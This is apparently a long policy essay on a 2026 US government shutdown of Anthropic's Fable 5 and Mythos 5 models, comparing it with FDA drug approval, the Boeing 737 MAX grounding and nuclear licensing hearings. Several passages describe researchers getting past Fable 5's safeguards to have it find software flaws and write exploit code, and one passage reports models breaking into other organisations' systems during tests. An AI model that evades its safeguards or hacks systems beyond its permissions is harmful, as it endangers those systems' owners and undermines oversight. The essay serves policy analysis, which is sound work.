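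The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time. Many people also used the models through other companies' products. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a client advisory from the law firm Greenberg Traurig, warns that the controls could cover any internal tool or automated agent that passes requests to the models. Within hours, Anthropic had switched off both models for all customers, including Americans, but its older models stayed available.

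Strictly speaking, the government did not order a worldwide shutdown. But David Sacks, the White House's former chief AI adviser, says officials had already asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model. The result was therefore close to what they had wanted.

### Notice, reasons and appeal

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, in which the Commerce Department tells one company that it now needs a licence for certain exports. These letters are private, can take effect at once, and avoid the public consultation that normally precedes a new regulation. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* explains that Commerce has used them fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular customers in China. Commerce had never before used one to put a product off limits to every foreigner in the world.

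The State, Defense and Energy departments review applications for export licences, but the letter that made Anthropic need a licence did not go to them for review. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the export-control bureau, told a House committee in July that no such review was required, S&P Global (2026) reported.

Anthropic had no formal notice, but it knew officials were unhappy. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) cites a Politico report that the administration had asked the company to pull Fable 5 voluntarily and that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had resisted. Lutnick's letter did not explain why the restrictions were necessary. Anthropic says the government gave it only verbal evidence.

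The order was hard to appeal. Under the department's rules, a company can ask the under secretary in charge of the bureau to reconsider, but that was Kessler, whose superior had signed the letter. Going to court is also difficult, because the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts the department's decisions from the usual judicial review of federal agencies. A challenger generally has to show that the department exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution.

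There was a serious argument that the Commerce Department had exceeded its legal powers. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies the two provisions Lutnick relied on. One lets the department set interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The other covers items that might reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia, but Lutnick applied it to foreigners from every country.

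Both provisions apply only if using a model over the internet counts as exporting it. In three opinions between 2009 and 2014, the bureau advised that remote use of software is not an export if the user never receives the technology or source code. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests its members thought the existing law did not cover it.

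Commerce could respond that people can copy much of a model's ability by asking it a vast number of questions and training another model on the answers. Anthropic has accused Chinese laboratories of doing this. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds this argument weak, because giving a foreigner in the United States a finished program does not count as a deemed export, even though an engineer could reverse-engineer its source code. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, is more sympathetic to the government. He calls the legal framework plausible on its face and suggests that some of a model's answers might be controlled technology if they help someone build a cyberweapon. That theory would better support an order restricting particular kinds of answers than one restricting all access, including for harmless questions.

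### The government's case and Anthropic's

Sacks gave the fullest public account of the government's reasons. According to Rozenshtein, Sacks said that a "highly credible trusted partner" of both Anthropic and the government had shown it could get past Fable 5's safeguards. He called the weakness grave and said it enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". He also said the administration used export controls reluctantly, after Anthropic had refused to repair or withdraw the model and had put a consumer product ahead of safety. Kessler later said the government based the decision on its own evaluation of the risks of letting the model spread. He denied that it was based on a phone call from Amazon's chief executive, as press reports had implied it was.

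Anthropic confirmed that the report came from researchers at Amazon, which is one of its largest investors and supplies much of its computing power. The researchers had got Fable 5 to identify a number of software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit a flaw. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic says that when it repeated the exercise, several less capable models found the same flaws. Every model it tested could produce the same demonstration, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. The company concluded that the bypass had given access only to routine defensive work, which its filters block as a precaution.

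Anthropic also objected to the standard that one narrow bypass justifies a recall. It thinks no developer can currently make a model impossible to jailbreak, so this standard would stop nearly all new releases. It still said the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

Anthropic had a lot of money at stake, but outsiders with the report could check its claim about other models. R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* cites a cybersecurity researcher who had reviewed the findings and thought Amazon's researchers had asked only what "normal defenders would ask AI". If a Chinese model can do the same work, keeping foreigners away from Fable 5 does little to stop Chinese intelligence from doing it.

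The government has a better argument than the one Sacks made in public. Amazon's researchers got past the filters, which may matter more than the flaws they found. Only the safeguards separate Fable 5 from Mythos 5, which Anthropic itself says finds and exploits software flaws better than any other model. Anthropic also expects someone to eventually find a universal jailbreak. On 12 June officials could not be sure that the reported bypass was the worst one available. This argument would also explain why they singled out Anthropic's models even though GPT-5.5 could do the same things in the test.

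Another possible explanation is retaliation. In February the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after the company refused to let it use Claude for surveillance or autonomous weapons, and the two were still in court when the export controls came. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the controls as proof that he had been right to throw the company out. None of this shows that Commerce acted out of spite, and Amazon had little reason to invent a problem with a company it part-owns. In *The Anthropic episode*, Christakis leaves open whether the order reflected a legitimate security concern or a disproportionate response. Outsiders can't settle that without the government's own assessment.

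### How access returned

The models came back in stages, starting with Mythos 5, the more dangerous one. In a letter of 26 June, Lutnick let Anthropic supply it to a list of approved organisations, citing "significant progress" and the company's promise to work with the government on standards and releases (Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026)). The list covered more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. He also exempted Anthropic's foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. On 30 June he dropped the requirement for both models, and Fable 5 became available to the public again the next day.

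By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique more than 99 per cent of the time. The filter also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming. If Anthropic is right that the technique was harmless, the change made the model slightly less useful and added very little safety.

The government gained more lasting concessions. Anthropic promised to give it early access to models that significantly advance capabilities relevant to national security, to report serious jailbreaks quickly, and to set aside staff and computing power for joint research. Anthropic also began drafting a common scale for jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The scale would score how much a jailbreak adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, and how easily others could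 find it. No such scale existed on 12 June, so the government and Anthropic had no shared criteria and argued about different things.

The shutdown also harmed other organizations. The UK's AI Security Institute lost access to models it was testing. Legion LegalTech, a small San Jose company with developers in Canada, makes software for lawyers that depends on Anthropic's models. It sued the government on 23 June, calling the harm "immediate, irreparable, and existential" (The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026)). Legion dropped the case after access returned, so no judge decided whether the order was lawful. One of its lawyers, Diana Shutzer, said the case had been about whether an agency can shut off commercial AI "without warning, without evidence, and without process" (Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export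 Controls in Law360* (2026)).

### GPT-5.6

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-5.6 to everyone on 26 June. Instead it began with a preview for about 20 government-approved partners, according to The Next Web (2026). OpenAI said it had limited the release at the government's request, and called this a "short-term step" towards wider availability. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, announced the change as "Bad news". On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI the "green light" for a broad launch, which followed on 9 July.

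The delay lasted about two weeks, and the public learned of no particular fault in the model. The government did not issue an order. OpenAI had agreed to a request, but it did so two weeks after seeing Anthropic lose its main product for declining one.

### The framework that nobody outside may read

The administration finished the review framework around its deadline of 1 August. Forlini (2026) reported in *White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* that officials went through it on 4 August with companies including Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic. The officials did not plan to publish it. Most of what the public knows about it comes from people who described it to journalists.

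According to Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework*, the framework covers closed models, whose weights the developer does not release, if they have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national security risks. It does not clearly define either condition. During the 30-day review, the developer must limit its employees' access to the model, keep it in a high-security environment and log everyone who uses it. Officials from several parts of the administration carry out the review, with no single office in charge. They encouraged companies to submit models that are nearly ready for release.

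The framework excludes open-weight models and states that nothing in it restricts them after release. A review before release would be most valuable for these models, since nobody can recall the copies afterwards. But the strongest of them are Chinese, so a voluntary American review would not cover them. A source told Axios that the framework depends on companies wanting to be in the government's "good graces", and that "China doesn't care about that" (Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026)).

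Under the executive order, the NSA uses a classified test of hacking abilities to decide which models are covered, and shares its assessments with developers "as appropriate". This adds another uncertainty, because a company may learn that its model is covered without learning the threshold, and the public may not learn either.

Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, whom Forlini quotes, called the decision not to publish the framework "baffling" and objected to governing such an important technology by "secret, voluntary rules". According to Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, a coalition of left-wing and right-wing groups asked the White House to publish it, and officials had largely left open-source developers out of the preview. In October two Democratic senators asked how much the industry had influenced the framework (Gold (2026), in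 *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework*). It was still unpublished on 13 October, when Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, listed what outsiders did not know, including which models it covers. Two weeks earlier the White House had announced another executive order and an accord with the industry, and the vice president had praised working with AI companies rather than regulating them (Robles (2026), in *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*).

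### Is this licensing?

Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from a left-leaning think tank, argues that the framework is "voluntary" in name only. On this view no single step created a licensing system, but together the export controls, OpenAI's limited launch and the later green light amount to one. An AI executive told Politico much the same, calling the result "a de facto European-style licensing regime". (The comparison is unfair to Europe, where a company can release a frontier model without asking the Commission.)

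Between 12 and 30 June 2026, Anthropic could not lawfully give Fable 5 or Mythos 5 to a foreigner without a licence. The dispute is over whether other developers now need permission too.

The executive order's licensing clause says that "nothing in this section" authorises a mandatory scheme, so officials cannot use the order as the legal basis for one. But the clause does not stop Commerce from requiring a licence under the export-control statute, and another clause expressly preserves such powers. The letter of 12 June therefore contradicted the spirit of the order but probably not its wording.

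The US approach also differs from a licence in practice. No law barred OpenAI from launching GPT-5.6 on its planned date. The framework doesn't cover developers of open-weight models or, it seems, many companies with less advanced models. The government has used compulsion only once, against models already in use, which is closer to a recall than to a permit.

The best evidence for the label "de facto licensing" is Kessler's answer in July to Ami Bera, a Democratic congressman, who asked whether the government could make the next developer come forward. Kessler replied that the bureau has "tools at our disposal" for restricting models, and that companies thinking of skipping the order's review now know it. A review is hardly voluntary if the official in charge of export controls describes the penalty for skipping it. The label is therefore fair for the few companies that build the most capable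 closed models, but exaggerated for the rest of the industry.

But a formal licensing system would normally let a company read the criteria before applying, receive a written decision and appeal a refusal. Robotaxi companies in California have most of these protections. OpenAI received only a request, and once it agreed, neither it nor anyone else had a decision to challenge. Saif Khan, who advised the Biden administration on technology, called the approvals "opaque, almost vibes-based" (PYMNTS).

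### What the public lacked

On 18 June four members of the House, two from each party, sent Lutnick twelve questions (Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026)). The questions show how little anybody outside the dispute knew. The members asked what technical tests the decision was based on, who had run them, whether other available models had the same ability, and whether the department had given Anthropic a chance to fix the problem. They asked what would persuade the department to lift the controls and who would decide. They also asked whether the department had followed the statute's public notice process for controls on emerging technology and, if not, why it thought it could skip that process.

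Other authorities have acted nearly as fast and told the public more. When California's DMV suspended Cruise's driverless cars, it gave its legal grounds the same day and had to offer a prompt hearing. Italy's data protection authority published its order against ChatGPT and later the conditions for lifting it. The US government published no criteria before the Fable 5 order, held no public hearing and released no official record afterwards.

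The lack of a record matters as much to people who think the government was right. If Fable 5 was close to being a cyberweapon, the public had an interest in knowing whether the new filter was good enough to justify the model's return on 1 July. Anthropic says researchers at Commerce's testing centre agreed that both the old and the new safeguards were extraordinarily strong. The public has only Anthropic's account of this assessment, which is reassuring about the new filter but makes the original order harder to understand.

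Nobody outside had a formal way to start the process either. Amazon's findings reached senior officials because Amazon is a very large company with access to them. An independent researcher who finds a jailbreak can submit it to a programme Anthropic set up after the shutdown, but Anthropic decides how to respond. Legion's suit suggests that a customer who loses money might have standing to challenge a shutdown, though no court ruled on that. Someone who wanted a model taken offline would have a much weaker claim.

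Secrecy also makes favouritism hard to detect. The Center for American Progress points out that an administration could secretly give one political party's national committee early access to a new model and deny it to the other's. There is no evidence that this has happened, but the government helps choose the trusted partners, and outsiders have no list to check. The Center accepts that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate, and that a different administration might have done the same.

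### The case for speed and secrecy

A government cannot hold a public consultation about a weakness that attackers could use the same day. A new regulation takes months, and publishing the method before Anthropic had fixed the weakness would have shown attackers how to exploit it. Keeping the threshold secret is also useful. If the NSA published its test, a developer could train a model to score just below the threshold, and foreign intelligence services could learn which abilities worry the United States most. "Is informed" letters are private for a similar reason, since a public warning about a suspicious buyer would also alert the buyer.

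These reasons justify acting first and keeping technical details secret, but they don't explain why the government withheld its legal reasoning. Bloomberg made that reasoning public within four days by printing the letter, apparently without harming security. The reasons for secrecy also became much weaker after 30 June. Anthropic had blocked the technique by then, and it published a general account of the weakness and its own test results. The government could have published its assessment at the same level of detail. The case for hiding the August framework is even weaker, because the executive order classifies only the test of hacking abilities. Rules about who may see a model during review, or how a company requests a review, would hardly help an attacker.

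Some evidence may have to stay secret permanently. The four House members allowed for this by offering to hear it in a classified session. Representatives whom voters can remove could then have judged whether the evidence supported the order, even though the session would not have informed the public directly.

The department could also have imposed a narrower restriction. Rasser (2026) argues in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* that the United States has neither a standard way to assess the security of frontier models nor proportionate remedies when it finds a problem, and so resorts to blunt ones. Bills in Congress would write such a power into statute. But even under existing law, Lutnick could have exempted Anthropic's foreign employees from the start, as he did for Mythos 5 two weeks later. Until then, the order barred some of Anthropic's researchers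 from using the models whose safeguards the company was trying to repair.

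## Medicines and aircraft: approval before use and withdrawal afterwards

American companies need approval from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before they can sell a new medicine, and from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) before they can sell a new model of airliner. The law sets out broadly what they must prove to get it. Anthropic had no such guidance in June 2026, when it learned by letter that it needed a licence to let foreigners use Fable 5. Both agencies can also take a product out of use after approving it. The FDA took four years to withdraw Makena, a drug for pregnant women, after the drug failed its decisive trial. The FAA grounded the Boeing 737 MAX three days after the model's second crash, when much of the world had already done so.

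### What a drug maker must prove

The FDA got its main powers after disasters. In 1937 a Tennessee company dissolved an antibacterial drug in a sweet-tasting antifreeze and sold it without testing whether it was poisonous. More than 100 people died, most of them children. A law passed the next year made companies submit new drugs for review before selling them, but doctors could still give unapproved drugs to any number of patients as an "experiment". As the lawyer Andrew Tutt recounts in *An FDA for Algorithms* (2017), one manufacturer distributed tens of thousands of doses of the sedative thalidomide this way before it applied for approval. The FDA held up the application for a year because the company's claims did not match even basic animal tests. During that year doctors abroad found that thalidomide caused severe birth defects. Thousands of children were born with disabilities worldwide,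 but only a handful in the United States.

Since 1962 a company has had to provide substantial evidence that a new drug works, in addition to showing that it is safe. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safe before sale* (2023), a British study of what AI regulators could learn from the FDA, describes the usual steps. The company tests the drug on animals and then needs the FDA's approval for its plan to test it on people. Human trials normally have three phases.

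| Phase | Participants | Duration | What the company studies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Fewer than 100 | Several months | Safety and dose |
| 2 | Up to several hundred patients | Up to two years | Whether the drug works, and its side effects |
| 3 | Up to 3,000 | One to four years | Effectiveness and adverse reactions |

FDA staff then examine the data, sometimes inspect the company's records, and either approve the drug for a stated use or ask for more evidence. The burden of proof is on the company, so it cannot sell the drug if the evidence is inconclusive.

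### Committees, petitions and lawsuits

One way the public can try to influence the FDA is through the advisory committees it may consult on difficult decisions. These committees can include patients and consumer representatives as well as scientists, and they often hear from the public. The FDA does not have to follow their votes. Members with conflicts of interest are supposed to stay out, but according to the Ada Lovelace Institute, the FDA regularly waives this rule because it depends on their expertise.

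Anyone can also file a citizen petition asking the FDA to act, for example by withdrawing a drug. The agency must respond, though it may reply only that it needs more time.

Outsiders find it difficult to use lawsuits to force the FDA to approve or withdraw a drug. In 2007 a federal appeals court held that terminally ill patients have no constitutional right to drugs the FDA has not approved. In 2024 the Supreme Court unanimously rejected a case against the abortion drug mifepristone because the doctors who brought it did not prescribe the drug and had no standing.

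### Makena

Makena was an injection meant to prevent premature birth in women who were pregnant with one baby and had previously given birth early. The FDA approved it in February 2011 under a faster procedure for serious conditions without adequate treatment. In the first trial, women who took the drug were less likely to give birth before 37 weeks than women who did not. The trial had not shown that their babies were healthier or more likely to survive, but the FDA thought such a benefit was reasonably likely. It let the company sell the drug on condition that the company ran a second trial to find out.

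The second trial had nearly four times as many participants. According to the consumer group Public Citizen, the manufacturer announced on 8 March 2019 that Makena had made no significant difference to births before 35 weeks or to the babies' health and survival. That October the group asked the FDA to withdraw the drug immediately, and it received an interim response almost six months later (Public Citizen, *Petition to the FDA to Ban the Drug Hydroxyprogesterone Caproate (Makena)*, 2019). An FDA advisory committee had meanwhile also recommended withdrawal, and the agency took nearly another year to propose it (Mezher, *FDA seeks withdrawal of Makena, generics from market*, 2020).

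The manufacturer, AMAG, had a right to a hearing and asked for one within days. Another company, Covis, then bought AMAG and took over the case. The FDA granted the request ten months later, in August 2021, and preparations, including disputes about documents, took over a year. The hearing took place over three days in October 2022. *Presiding Officer's Written Report Summarizing Public Hearing and Providing Recommendations* (Witten, 2023) describes it in detail. Twenty members of the public spoke, including patients and doctors. The committee's 15 voting members, who included one consumer representative and one patient representative, voted unanimously that the second trial had not confirmed any benefit to babies, a conclusion Covis accepted. On whether the evidence as a whole showed that Makena prevented premature birth, 13 voted no, one voted yes and one abstained.

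Covis argued that the second trial did not overturn the first trial's result because it had mostly enrolled women outside the United States who were at lower risk. This was plausible, since a drug can help one group and not another, but FDA scientists had looked for a benefit among higher-risk women in the second trial and found none. The FDA withdrew Makena and eight generic versions on 6 April 2023 (FDA, 2023), more than four years after the second trial's results and twelve years after approval.

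Doctors could keep prescribing Makena for those four years, even though it had failed the test set for it. Some of the delay protected Covis's right to answer the case against the drug, and many obstetricians opposed withdrawal because they had no proven alternative to offer. But if the law had provided for it, the FDA could have suspended sales and still given Covis a fair hearing. Congress changed the withdrawal procedure in December 2022, too late to affect a case already under way.

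Withdrawal did not remove every dose either. The FDA acknowledged that some of the drug was already in circulation, and Public Citizen warned that doctors could keep prescribing versions mixed by pharmacies, which it had asked to have banned in its 2019 petition. Regulators would have a similar problem with an open-weight model, but pharmacies are easier to control because regulators can find them and revoke their licences, which may not be possible with everyone who holds a copy of the model.

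The open record is the best part of the Makena case. Anyone could read the questions put to the committee, watch the hearing and compare the votes with the final decision. Outsiders could do none of these things when the US government took Fable 5 offline.

### How an airliner gets its certificate

The FAA certifies an aircraft's design, which it calls a type, and then issues an airworthiness certificate for each aircraft built to that design. A manufacturer that modifies an old design can ask for an amended type certificate instead of a new one. Boeing did this with the 737 MAX, the twelfth derivative of an airliner first certified in 1967. The FAA granted the amended certificate on 8 March 2017.

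Under a programme introduced in 2005, the FAA authorises employees of manufacturers to do much of the checking on its behalf. They know the aircraft better than most government engineers could, and the FAA would need far more staff without them. But they are supposed to represent the regulator while being paid by the company it regulates. A 2015 settlement between the FAA and Boeing had to specify that the two people running Boeing's programme "will not advocate" for the company.

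*The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, found that this delegation had gone too far. In several cases, Boeing employees acting on the FAA's behalf had raised concerns about the MAX inside the company without adequately informing the agency. In a survey of the FAA's certification staff, 54 per cent said the agency did not delegate appropriately, and 56 per cent thought outside influence on it was affecting safety.

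Under the EU's AI Act, most providers of high-risk systems will also assess their own systems. The 737 MAX case suggests that an authority overseeing them, even with the power to inspect everything, may not help much if it depends on the company to tell it what to inspect.

### Two crashes

The 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, which made it less stable in some situations. To compensate, Boeing added software called MCAS that could push the nose down without a command from the pilots. A single faulty sensor could set it off, and the pilots' manual did not mention it.

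On 29 October 2018 a Lion Air MAX crashed into the sea off Indonesia, killing all 189 people on board. The FAA let the model keep flying while Boeing redesigned the software. In January 2019 Boeing proposed that pilots moving from the previous 737 need only read about MCAS, without practising in a simulator. On 1 March the FAA agreed to evaluate the proposal but warned that it might not be enough. Nine days later an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed six minutes after take-off, killing 157 people and bringing the death toll from the two crashes to 346.

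In February 2019, between the crashes, FAA staff drafted a review of how they had certified MCAS, and the draft found no breach of the rules. Boeing and the FAA later maintained that the certification had complied with the rules, which the House committee's staff took as proof that the rules themselves were defective. That seems right, because a regulator can check every item on its list and still approve a lethal product if the list omits the important question. Here, that question was how real pilots would react when the software went wrong.

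### Who grounded it first

China was the first country to ground the MAX, on 11 March, the day after the second crash. South China Morning Post's *China taking lead to ground Boeing 737 MAX 8 signals challenge* reports that Ethiopia, Indonesia and Singapore were among those that followed. By 12 March Australia, Britain, France and Germany had also grounded it, and the European aviation authority grounded the aircraft across its region. Fortune (2019) noted that even close American allies were breaking with custom, because other countries had for decades generally accepted the FAA's judgement of what was safe to fly. Canada, New Zealand, Vietnam and the United Arab Emirates grounded the MAX on 13 March.

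On the evening of 12 March, the FAA still maintained that it had "no basis to order grounding the aircraft". It reversed itself a day later, as The Regulatory Review's *The Grounding of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2019) describes, and President Trump announced the decision that afternoon (Reints, *Trump Grounds All U.S. Boeing 737 Max Planes*, 2019). According to the FAA's head of safety, Boeing had called that morning with flight data showing that the two crashed aircraft had moved in similar ways. Boeing also reported that the position of a part found in the wreckage suggested MCAS could have been active.

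The FAA prided itself on acting only on data, which is usually a good habit for a safety agency. But once the MAX was certified, the FAA behaved as if somebody had to show that it was dangerous, whereas Boeing had needed to show that it was safe to get it certified. After two crashes of a nearly new model in five months, China again expected Boeing to show that the plane was safe. The FAA also got some of its decisive evidence from Boeing, just as California's DMV relied on Cruise for video of the accident involving the company's car.

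The FAA's legal power to ground the MAX was never in doubt. Its grounding order, *Operators of Boeing Company Model 737-8 and Boeing Company Model 737-9 Airplanes* (2019), took effect immediately under a law on aviation emergencies, though aircraft already in the air could continue to their next planned landing. The order gave the reasons for the grounding, and anyone with a "substantial interest" in it had 60 days to challenge it in a federal appeals court. An airline losing money could use that right, but the right didn't help a passenger who had wanted the MAX grounded in November 2018.

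### The conditions for its return

The grounding lasted 20 months. The FAA's *Boeing 737 MAX Timeline* (2020) lists the steps required before the aircraft could return to service. Boeing redesigned the software to use both of the aircraft's flight control computers at once, and the FAA tested what happened when parts of the system failed. Airline crews from the United States, Mexico and elsewhere tried the new procedures, and regulators from Brazil, Canada and Europe helped to evaluate the pilot training. Independent experts who had played no part in the original certification reviewed the changes. Steve Dickson, the FAA's administrator and a pilot, flew the aircraft for two hours.

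The public could comment on the design changes to the Boeing 737 MAX until September 2020 and on the pilot training until November. The FAA lifted the grounding order on 18 November, but airlines still had to modify each grounded aircraft and train their pilots before carrying passengers. FAA inspectors, not Boeing's employees, would examine every newly built MAX in person and issue its certificate.

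Relatives of the dead had influence mainly through Congress. Paul Njoroge, who lost his wife, three children and mother-in-law in the Ethiopian crash, testified to the House committee. He could sway legislators, but he had no vote on whether the aircraft flew again.

Officials make the decisions in both regimes, and the public has no veto. Patients and passengers can comment, petition and sometimes sue, and a few sit on committees. Reactor licensing gives outsiders more scope to contest a decision, through formal public hearings. The FDA and FAA protect the public mainly through their power to refuse companies, and when they are slow to use it, nobody outside the agencies has an equivalent power.

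### What approval costs and what it prevents

The best-known argument against requiring approval for drugs is that people die waiting for it. In 1973 the economist Sam Peltzman estimated that the 1962 rule had more than halved the number of new drugs reaching the American market each year, and that patients had lost more from it than they gained. The pharmacologist William Wardell found that many drugs became available in Britain well before they did in the United States, a delay that became known as the "drug lag". Critics replied that the number of new drugs had begun to fall before 1962 and had fallen in other countries too, and that some of the missing drugs would have been of little use. The FDA began reviewing drugs much faster after 1992, when companies started paying fees that let it hire more reviewers.

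The critics' reply weakens Peltzman's estimate, but requiring approval before use still has drawbacks. The three phases of human trials can take more than six years. A multi-stage trial can cost tens of millions of dollars, which the Ada Lovelace Institute says favours large companies, reduces competition and raises prices. Officials also have a reason to be too cautious, because people harmed by an approved drug can name the agency that approved it, while patients whom an earlier approval would have saved usually never find that out.

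Thalidomide is the standard example of the benefits of approval before use. It is a good argument for letting a regulator hold back a product, but a weaker one for the 1962 rule requiring proof that a drug works, because the FDA kept thalidomide off the market under the older law. Makena is better evidence for that rule. Its first trial looked promising, and the FDA relaxed its usual standard because the need was urgent, but a larger trial later found no benefit.

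The effect of certification is harder to isolate for aircraft. Flying had become much safer in the two decades before the MAX, but pilot training and accident investigations contributed to that along with certification. The MAX shows that certification can fail badly, but it is little help in estimating how many dangerous designs certification stops, because manufacturers abandon or correct those designs before the aircraft carry passengers.

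### An FDA for algorithms?

Tutt proposed that the most complex and dangerous algorithms should need approval from a federal agency modelled on the FDA. Most software would be exempt. A developer would have to show that its algorithm was safe and effective for its intended use, and that the developer had taken adequate steps against misuse. Tutt thought lawsuits would come too late and often fail, because harm from an algorithm is hard to trace. If a hiring program passes over women, for example, the cause may be a programming error, prejudice in the data it learned from, or chance.

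The Ada Lovelace Institute recommended an approval stage for general-purpose models like GPT-4 and a second one for high-risk products built on them. *Certified Safe* (2024), which cites Daniel Carpenter and Carson Ezell's paper *An FDA for AI?*, also argues for requiring approval of frontier models, but only after regulators have built other capacities.

The FDA judges a drug's benefits and risks for a stated use. Amsterdam's welfare algorithm also had a stated use, as does a robotaxi, so approval could work in much the same way for them. A chatbot has too many uses, from writing poems to writing malware, for anyone to run a trial of each. AI Now Institute's *What can we learn from the FDA model for AI regulation* therefore argues that FDA-style approval fits finished applications best and may be unworkable for the models they are built on.

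Events in 2026 suggest that a regulator could refuse a model for a specific dangerous ability without defining the model's proper use. The US government's classified test checks whether a model is exceptionally good at hacking, whatever its developer intends it for. This approach would cover only the dangers someone had thought to test for.

### Measuring harm

Tutt's sample standard for a self-driving car is that the developer must show, with 95 per cent confidence, fewer than 1.13 fatal accidents per 100 million miles. This is admirably clear but very demanding. If a fleet has no fatal accidents at all in *n* miles, the highest rate still compatible with that record at 95 per cent confidence is about 3 ÷ *n*. To get below Tutt's limit, the fleet would have to drive roughly 265 million miles without a single fatal accident:

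*n* = 3 ÷ (1.13 ÷ 100,000,000) ≈ 265,000,000

In practice, a company can drive that far only once it has permission to run a large commercial fleet. So the standard would work as a condition for staying on the road, or for expanding in stages as drug trials do, but not for starting. Less serious injuries are common enough to measure much sooner.

There is less agreement about what to count for chatbots, as the dispute over Fable 5's jailbreak showed. Tutt suggested ranking algorithms by complexity, and put those that could pass for a human in conversation in the second-highest class. Today's chatbots can do that, so the scale would rank a harmless homework helper above software that steers a lorry. Ranking systems by the damage they could do would be more useful.

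### A product that keeps changing

A drug keeps the same chemical formula after it passes its trials, whereas AI developers frequently update their models and filters, and a change in either can create new risks or remove old ones. For medical software, the FDA lets a developer agree a plan for future changes, make those changes without a new approval, and apply again only for a new use. By May 2024 the FDA had authorised more than 800 medical devices that use AI, according to *Certified Safe*. A regulator can therefore approve many AI products, but most medical software falls outside the highest risk class and gets a much lighter review than a new drug.

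Under lighter review, companies can get some medical devices cleared by comparing them with an approved predecessor, and after several generations a product can differ greatly from the one originally examined. The 737 MAX had a similar history. If regulators treated each new AI model as a small change to the last, they could repeat the mistake within a few years, rather than the fifty it took with the 737. *FDA Perspective on the Regulation of Artificial Intelligence in Health Care* calls for repeated checks on how AI software performs where it is used, and for special methods for evaluating language models.

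### A regulator that can refuse

In 2023 the FDA had some 18,000 staff and a budget of around $8 billion, about half of it from company fees. The Ada Lovelace Institute wants an AI regulator with funding comparable to that of medicines or aviation regulators. The EU's AI Office, with its small safety staff, is far from that. A regulator this small could reject an obviously bad application but would struggle to find the equivalent of MCAS in one that looked good.

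*Safe before sale* assumed that regulators would first learn from disclosure and light requirements, and gain the power to refuse approval later. The order was different in the United States, where the government effectively stopped Fable 5 before it had published any standard for a safe model and before an independent agency existed to apply one. The main gap is now less the power to refuse than the standards and institutions needed to make a refusal or an approval trustworthy.

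Some critics oppose creating an approval agency for AI. *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* argues that requiring approval for tools that generate speech resembles censorship before publication, which the US Constitution almost always forbids. It prefers voluntary testing and early access for people who defend computer systems. The censorship objection is strong against an agency that judges a chatbot's political opinions but weaker against one that tests whether a model can break into a hospital's computers. American courts have not yet settled which kinds of review the Constitution allows.

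In the incidents of 2026, approval before sale would have come too late to protect the victims, because the OpenAI and Anthropic models broke into other organisations' systems during tests. The Ada Lovelace Institute put its approval stage just before a model goes on the market, as the most obvious point at which risks can spread. A drug company needs the FDA's permission to begin testing on people as well as to sell, a requirement that is usually left out of the comparison with AI. The nearest equivalent for AI would be to have a regulator approve the containment before a developer tests a model's ability to hack.

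## Nuclear reactors and data centres: public hearings and votes

People who live near a proposed reactor in the United States can require the regulator to hear their objections before it grants a licence. Patients and airline passengers have no such right over new drugs and airliners. In a few places, voters have stopped a reactor by vote. In November 2026, dozens of American communities voted on data centres, which house the computers that train and run AI models.

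### Who gets a hearing

The hearing right comes from section 189a of the Atomic Energy Act of 1954. The current text, *Hearings and judicial review* in the U.S. Code, requires the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to give a hearing to "any person whose interest may be affected" when it grants, suspends, revokes or amends a licence. That person becomes a party to the case and can submit evidence and appeal. A construction permit requires a hearing even if nobody asks for one.

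The NRC gives "affected" a narrower meaning than the word usually has. In *Quivira Mining Company* (1998), the commissioners held that a petitioner must show a specific injury that the licence would cause and that a favourable decision would probably prevent. Purely economic losses do not count. For a new reactor, the NRC normally presumes that anyone living within about 50 miles is affected. Changes to an existing licence are harder to contest. In a case about the Millstone plant in Connecticut, the NRC looked for an "obvious potential for offsite consequences" or some other plausible risk of injury. A licensing board had refused a citizens' group a hearing there because the change concerned a sump pump.

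Living near a reactor is also not enough to secure the right to intervene in its licensing case. In 1972 a group called BPI asked to intervene in one such case and, according to the court record on Justia, named members who lived where a major accident would cause grave contamination. The licensing board refused, and a federal appeals court upheld the refusal because the regulator could demand more than proof of an affected interest, according to ELR's summary, *BPI v. Atomic Energy Comm'n* (1974).

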